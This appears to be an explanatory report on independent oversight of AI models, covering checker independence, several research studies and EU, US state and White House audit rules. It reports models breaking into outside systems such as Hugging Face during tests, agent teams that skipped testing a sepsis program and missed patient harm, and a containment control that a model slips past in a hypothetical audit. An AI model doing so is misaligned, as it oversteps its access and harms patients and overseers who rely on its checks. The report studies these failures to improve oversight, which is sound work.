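Using a second copy of the same model as the checker provides the weakest form of separation. The second copy can review the work without the first copy's notes or earlier conversation, and new instructions can direct it to different problems. But it had the same training, so it is likely to share the first copy's blind spots.

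Hiding who wrote a text is an easy way to improve an AI system's judgment of it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favour the identity they are told they have, even if it is not their real one. A company can reduce that effect by removing names from the material and from the judge's instructions, much as universities mark exams anonymously. Removing names does not correct errors that the models share, such as a misunderstanding of chemistry.

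Giving the checker different training is more promising, and one experiment tested this fairly directly. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues studied activation oracles, models that describe in words what is happening inside another model. According to Mint Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), they built one oracle from a model with an artificial fixation on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but detected the other one. The researchers had planted these quirks, which were harmless, but a checker built from a deceptive model might likewise be slow to notice deception.

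Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues studied two sets of questions and found that being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points in one set and 7 in the other. Companies train their models on much of the same public text and often use similar methods, which may explain why their models share so many mistakes.

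AI judges do show some preference for models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge descriptions of images and found that, in nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models score stories and found only a slight preference for their own family. The character that developers had trained into a judge also changed its scores, so two judges from the same family can disagree.

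Using a checker from a different company also removes a commercial conflict of interest. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models asked to rank AI products placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. The bias is small, but a company that sells both a model and the tool for checking it has little reason to look for such bias.

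In IEEE's terms, a judge from an outside maker can be managerially and financially independent of the developer without much technical independence. The best way to establish technical independence is to measure it. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers, and Goel and colleagues want developers to publish their models' answers to individual questions so that others can compare the models' mistakes. Someone other than the developer should also choose the judge. Otherwise the developer could try several and keep the most lenient, as bond issuers could with rating agencies.

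### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

AI agents can also fail to check one another because each is given only part of the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal.

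The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so to catch 95% of cases the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

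Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

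On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it endangered patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Sagan's guards might relax because they expected a colleague to spot an intruder, whereas the agents often kept to their assigned part of the program, which is usually what a developer wants.

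No form of peer review that Srinivasan and colleagues tried consistently closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. They tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system.

Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the finished system, and authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points across the five models, compared with an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work raised it by 15 points, and the two measures together raised it by 32. The combination was the most reliable, since the first measure alone had uneven results with two of the models.

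The safety lead was another copy of the same model, so different training cannot explain its success. It had a clear duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it, which NASA's safety staff often lacked. Naming a lead is a good remedy for problems nobody checks, but it would probably not catch a mistake that every copy makes.

The study covers only Anthropic's Claude models. Another Claude model read the transcripts to determine whether agents had tested the program or ignored a problem, so this evidence comes from a model related to the ones it was judging. The sepsis scores are more reliable because they came from counting the patients each program missed. The explanation for why teams did worse also fitted the news task less well.

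### Can models judge safety research?

Many decisions about AI safety can't be settled by such a count. For example, someone has to decide which research is worth doing before anyone knows whether it will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make this kind of judgement the way experienced safety researchers do.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, which researchers scored, discussed in pairs and then scored again. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals to which the researchers had confidently given clearly different scores. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other model did clearly better than chance, according to the full paper.

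Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the models reliably. But the results provide no evidence that a model that is good at other work will also be good at judging safety research.

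The experts' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%, and they sometimes disagreed because one person had misread the text. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with the experts might occasionally be right, but a company could not tell when it was.

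Models do much better at research when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models design experiments with measurable results, and the best model beat the human experts. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also found better training methods than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Benchmarks in that study measured whether the failures became rarer, so nobody had to trust an agent's opinion of its own idea.

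### Why it doesn't matter who wrote a proof

In mathematics, people can rely on an AI system's work without trusting the system. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can check them by multiplying 89 by 97, even if the person who supplied them is dishonest. Proof checkers such as Lean extend this to whole theorems. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

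The kernel has no information about the author, and how convincing an argument sounds does not affect its result. It is short enough for experts to inspect, and they can write a second kernel to check the first. The chance that a false proof passes can never exceed the kernel's own error rate, b, however often the author makes errors and whatever the value of r. Correlated errors therefore hardly matter if b is one in a million.

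This works because the theorem is an exact statement, the proof contains all the evidence for it, and a few fixed rules determine whether that evidence is enough. People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author says. For example, an AI system could correctly prove that every whole number that is both odd and even is greater than a billion. The proof would pass because no such numbers exist, but the result would be useless.

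Most safety judgements do not meet these conditions. Nobody has defined exactly what makes an AI model safe, and much of the evidence will come from how the model behaves with people and in situations its testers have not imagined. Some parts of the problem are exact enough for a program to check, such as whether an agent has permission to open a file or how many sepsis patients a classifier misses. But a program cannot decide whether catching 95% of those patients is enough, or whether the next hospital's patients will resemble the 100 in the test.

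When an AI checker finds a fault, it can still offer something close to proof. If it reports a question that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, a person can put the same question to the model and read the answer. It then doesn't matter which company made the checker or how similar the two models are. If the checker reports that it found nothing, a person has no such answer to check, and the report is only as good as the checker's search, which depends on how hard it looked and whether it shares the model's blind spots.

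## What do current AI rules require of overseers, and what stronger arrangements are proposed?

Whether or not a checker finds a fault in an AI model, the company usually decides what to do next. Whether the company needs an outside checker depends on where it sells the model and which commitments it has signed. By December 2026, the European Union, three American states and the White House had adopted rules or commitments on outside checks. Most of these let the company check its own work or choose its outside checker.

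### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its most detailed pre-sale checks for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. If the product needs approval from a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved PIP's breast implants, that body also examines the AI. The other high-risk systems are those with sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control.

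For almost everything on that list, the maker self-certifies, meaning that it assesses its own system, declares that the system complies and applies the CE mark. For biometrics, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the maker can do this only if it has followed technical standards that the EU recognises. If those standards do not exist, or the maker departs from them, a notified body must assess the system.

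According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment should be limited at first because certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind. That was a fair description in 2024, but certifiers will not gain much experience while the law lets most makers skip outside assessment.

Where the Act does require a notified body, it is fairly strict about independence. The body cannot have a stake in the system, help design it, or sell consulting that conflicts with its judgement. The maker still chooses the body and pays its fee.

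These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The EU code and its two exceptions

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier AI companies make. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole EU market. The maker of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

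The requirement that an outsider do the testing comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act itself. The Commission published the code in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that accept the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model that poses a systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. If it found none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

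Both exceptions are sensible in principle. Repeating a full evaluation for a minor update would waste the time of the field's few hundred experts, and a company can't hire a qualified evaluator if none is available. But the company makes the first judgement in both cases. It decides whether the new model is similar enough to the old one, which is partly what an outside evaluator would check. It also decides which applicants are qualified, and it could end up with no evaluator if it offered a low fee or poor access.

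For each new model, the code requires the company to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include any outside evaluations, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain how the company chose the evaluator or why it didn't use one. The code also requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. This partly fills the gap left by the exceptions, but only once the model is on sale.

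### Three state laws, one with audits

California's SB 53, the law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each report on a new model must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

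New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions and requirements, apart from the audit that Illinois added. Sources disagree about whether New York also requires an audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* states that New York requires a single independent audit once a developer is large enough to fall under its law. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require any outside safety audit, and the other legal comparisons also treat the audit as what sets Illinois apart.

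Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law starts to apply in January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 1 January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). TechNet, an association of technology executives, was among those who objected to the audits during the legislative debate.

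NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits will establish whether a company has followed its own standards. This is useful, because companies have published many safety promises that no outsider has checked. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. An auditor could correctly find that a company had kept all its promises while its models remained dangerous. Illinois has also adopted the "auditee pays" arrangement, in which the company hires its own auditor.

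Few frontier developers could leave three large states to avoid these laws, so DWT considers the laws a national standard in practice. OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". But Congress has tried before to override state AI laws, and has more than a year to try again before the first Illinois audit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. More than 30 people sat at the table, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Microsoft was among the companies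 that did not sign.

The accord followed admissions by several AI companies that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering other systems "in unintended ways".
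2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this, receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

This closely resembles banks' internal oversight, with an outside auditor added. It improves on rules that deal only with releases by covering training, which matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The route to the board is also an improvement, because the employees who warned OpenAI about its monitoring had written to its executives.

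The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Some were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's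 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. By early December, none of the six companies appeared to have publicly named its auditor.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor breaks no law. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked in New Vision who would punish a company that failed to comply. He also thought that such voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially while the public is calling for regulation. A company that has publicly promised an audit would be embarrassed not to have one, but that pressure is weaker if nobody outside the company knows what the auditor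 found.

| Rule | Who must check | Required independence | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: most listed high-risk uses | The maker | None | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: biometrics | The maker if it follows recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | No stake in the system, no part in its design, no conflicting consulting | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: AI in products that already need outside approval | A notified body | The same | August 2028 |
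| EU Code of Practice | The company and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Evaluators must be independent, but the company appoints them | In use; Commission can enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
| California and New York | No outsider; the company discloses whether it used one | None | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| Illinois | A yearly outside auditor | An independent third party that the company hires | January 2028 |
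| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | "Independent", without a definition | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### What does "independent" mean in the accord?

*The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord, which is fewer than 400 words long, does not say who is qualified to carry out the independent assessments, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking. Another might agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never examines the greatest risks, and customers could then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

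Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors. But the gap is easy to confirm from the accord's terms, and Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows how an auditor can end up judging arrangements it advised on. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods and an independent review of the auditors' quality.

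A second auditor made a similar request three days later. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market also "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut". This argument also serves the auditor's own interests, but the cut-price audits in Gujarat show that undercutting is a real danger.

### The case for self-policing

Trump's main argument is that outsiders would struggle to do better. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration also worries that rules would slow an industry in which it wants to stay ahead of China. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’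 executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson added that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI.

The complexity of the models is a good reason to use the companies' knowledge, but outsiders can also contribute. METR and Redwood Research, for instance, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The accord itself calls for an external auditor, which would make little sense if outsiders could not understand the controls.

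Speed is a better argument for the accord. Its auditors are due by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois audits begin, and Congress has no agreed alternative. Rules written in 2024 would not have mentioned models that break into other companies during tests. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

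Supporters disagree about what should follow. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as treating the work as finished. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Musk said the companies had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord leaves the question open by allowing that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

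Other governments and at least one large company want stronger oversight. In a declaration on 21 September, over 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, called for compulsory tests of the leading models and for outside reviews, according to New Vision. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign. In December Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposed legally required government testing of the most advanced models before release, with qualified third parties assessing less risky ones. Microsoft builds its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so such a rule would affect its own business. The main objection is that the small American testing centre might not keep up with companies' releases, which would then be delayed.

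### Paying, assigning and inspecting the auditors

Most other proposals would keep private auditors but change who controls them. An auditor hired under the accord can lose next year's fee by upsetting the company. A pooled fund would remove that threat by collecting a compulsory levy from each frontier company and hiring the auditors itself, much as a central fund did in the Gujarat experiment.

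The money would not be hard to find. The deepest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost several million dollars a year for each company. At $5 million each, the six signatories would pay a total of $30 million a year, while the large technology firms are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Keeping the fund independent would be harder. Thousands of public companies pay for the PCAOB, the American inspector of auditors, so none has much influence over it. If six companies provided all of a fund's money, they could easily agree to press for a smaller levy or shallower audits. A legislature could reduce this risk by fixing the levy in law.

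Even with pooled fees, a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Suppose four firms are qualified, and their chances of reporting a serious fault are 95%, 90%, 80% and 50%. A company that wants to avoid a bad report will choose the fourth. If the fund assigns firms at random instead, the chance that a serious fault is reported rises from 50% to about 79%. The fourth firm also has less reason to stay lenient, because leniency no longer wins it customers.

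Random assignment may leave too few eligible auditors to choose from. A firm that has advised the company or owns its shares has to drop out, and another may lack the skills to audit the company's kind of model. If only one firm is left, random assignment makes no difference. Companies would also have to show their most valuable secrets to auditors they had not chosen. Longer assignments would help with both problems, because each auditor would have time to learn about a company and fewer firms would see its secrets.

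A different weakness is that nobody outside an audit firm can tell whether it did the work. An inspector of auditors would address this by picking some audits, reading the files, repeating some of the tests, and fining or banning careless firms. The PCAOB's inspections seem to have improved financial audits, but the PCAOB can compare an audit with detailed standards that AI does not yet have. An inspector of AI auditors would at first have to write standards as well as enforce them, using some of the same scarce experts. It would also need protection from politicians. The government's testing centre would be an obvious home, but the centre's independence from the White House is in doubt, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

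Accreditation is easier to introduce. Before audit firms start work, a recognised body would check that they have the skills, procedures and independence from clients that the job requires. International standards bodies published requirements in 2025 for firms that certify AI management systems, so part of the system already exists. Accreditation would answer Desai's question about who is qualified, but it favours firms with well-documented procedures, which a large accounting firm may find easier to produce than a small research group that is better at breaking into models. It is also weak evidence of how a firm will behave once it has clients. Germany had authorised TÜV Rheinland to assess medical devices, and TÜV still approved PIP.

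Cooling-off periods deal with evaluators who might go easy on a company because they hope to work there. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a version of this rule, which bars an audit firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm in the past year. Such a rule is more of a burden in AI than in accounting because experts are so scarce, so it might have to cover only lead auditors and anyone who signs a report.

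### Insurers and private regulators

Pooling and random assignment are meant to keep the auditor's employer from having a stake in a particular answer. Another approach is to have the audit bought by someone who needs an accurate answer, such as an insurer. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely it is, and can charge a careless company more. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed an electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, one of the best-known product testers. Something similar may be starting in AI. Desai mentions a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a start-up that combines AI standards with insurance, in which AI agents undergo new technical tests every quarter.

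Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate losses than for catastrophes, because an insurer cares about the losses it will pay for, and those may be a small part of the harm. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident costs the public $50 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the damage and has little reason to pay for expensive audits to prevent the rest. An insurer's interest in preventing harm also depends on the courts holding AI companies liable. Anthropic's prospectus described the legal claims the company might face as "significant and unpredictable", according to Duball. Some American insurers have responded to that uncertainty by seeking to exclude AI from their policies.

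The most ambitious proposal is to license private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would write detailed rules, monitor the company and enforce the rules. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

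This addresses the shortage of expertise in government, since private regulators could pay staff more. They could also change their rules faster than a legislature can. Under a related plan, the state would license independent verification organisations to certify AI companies that met the state's safety goals. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, originally offered certified companies some protection from lawsuits as an incentive, since certification would have been voluntary.

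Both plans usually let the company choose its overseer, and drivers in New York used the same freedom to find garages that would pass their cars. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch regulators that compete by being lenient. It could do that by counting accidents, if they were common enough. Suppose each company is meant to have at most one catastrophe per 1,000 years of operation, and a lax regulator lets six companies run three times that risk. After ten years, there is about a five-in-six chance that none of the six has had a catastrophe and the regulator's record looks perfect. The government would have to judge regulators by smaller incidents and near misses, or inspect their work directly, which requires some of the expertise that the plan was meant to let it do without.

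Protection from lawsuits makes this worse if the certificate is easy to get, because the company would face less pressure from both the courts and its overseer.

### A fault two weeks before a release

Suppose an AI company is due to release a new model in 14 days. Its outside auditor runs 100 trials of the control that should cut the model off when it tries to enter another company's systems. In five trials, the model gets through and no alarm sounds. The company's engineers think the auditor set up the test badly, and the sales team has already announced the release date.

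Under the White House accord, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and what happens to the finding depends on their contract. Managers can argue that the trials were outside the agreed scope, or ask the auditor to call the result preliminary. An auditor who refuses may not get the next contract. If the finding stands, it goes to the board's independent committee, which is supposed to ensure the company fixes the problem. This lets the auditor bypass the managers, provided the directors meet in time and don't simply accept the engineers' explanation. The accord sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the release to wait for it.

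The government might not hear about the fault either. Its task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But a company could argue that a failed test that harmed nobody in its own laboratory is not an incident. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies give security agencies early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, but this is also voluntary and the agencies cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If the directors side with the managers, the model comes out on day 14 and the public has no way of knowing about the five trials.

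**Under the EU code,** there may be no outside evaluator to find the fault, because the company could have used one of the two exceptions. If there is an evaluator, the company must take its result into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and it has promised not to release the model if they aren't. But the company still makes that decision itself, and an engineer who sincerely believes the test was flawed will probably call the risk acceptable.

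The difference is that the company must explain its decision to a regulator. Its report to the AI Office is due when the model goes on sale and must include the evaluator's findings if confidentiality allows. The company can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 working days later, so officials might not read about the five trials until three weeks after the release. They can then demand more information, test the model themselves, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. A company that expects this has a good reason to repair the control before release. But the model may have been in use for weeks before officials act, and withdrawing it would not undo a break-in that had already happened.

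Under a pooled fee with an inspector, the company does not choose the auditor and cannot end the contract. A pooled fund pays the auditor the same amount whatever the auditor finds. The auditor sends the result to the company, the board and the inspector on the same day, so managers cannot withhold it, though they can dispute it by sending the inspector evidence that the test was badly set up.

The inspector can settle much of that dispute with a second test. If the control fails in 5% of trials, a new team using its own set-up needs 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With access to the model, the team could probably run them within days. If it sees no failures, the engineers may have been right, and the first auditor has to explain the difference. Without this check, an auditor who loses nothing when a release is delayed might be too ready to raise an alarm.

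Stopping the release would take a law requiring a company to have the auditor's signed opinion before it releases a model. An unresolved fault would then hold up the launch, as a missing waiver was meant to hold up a Shuttle launch. Without such a law, the company can still release the model on day 14 even with the fund and the inspector in place, but the inspector will already have the auditor's report and the results of the second test.
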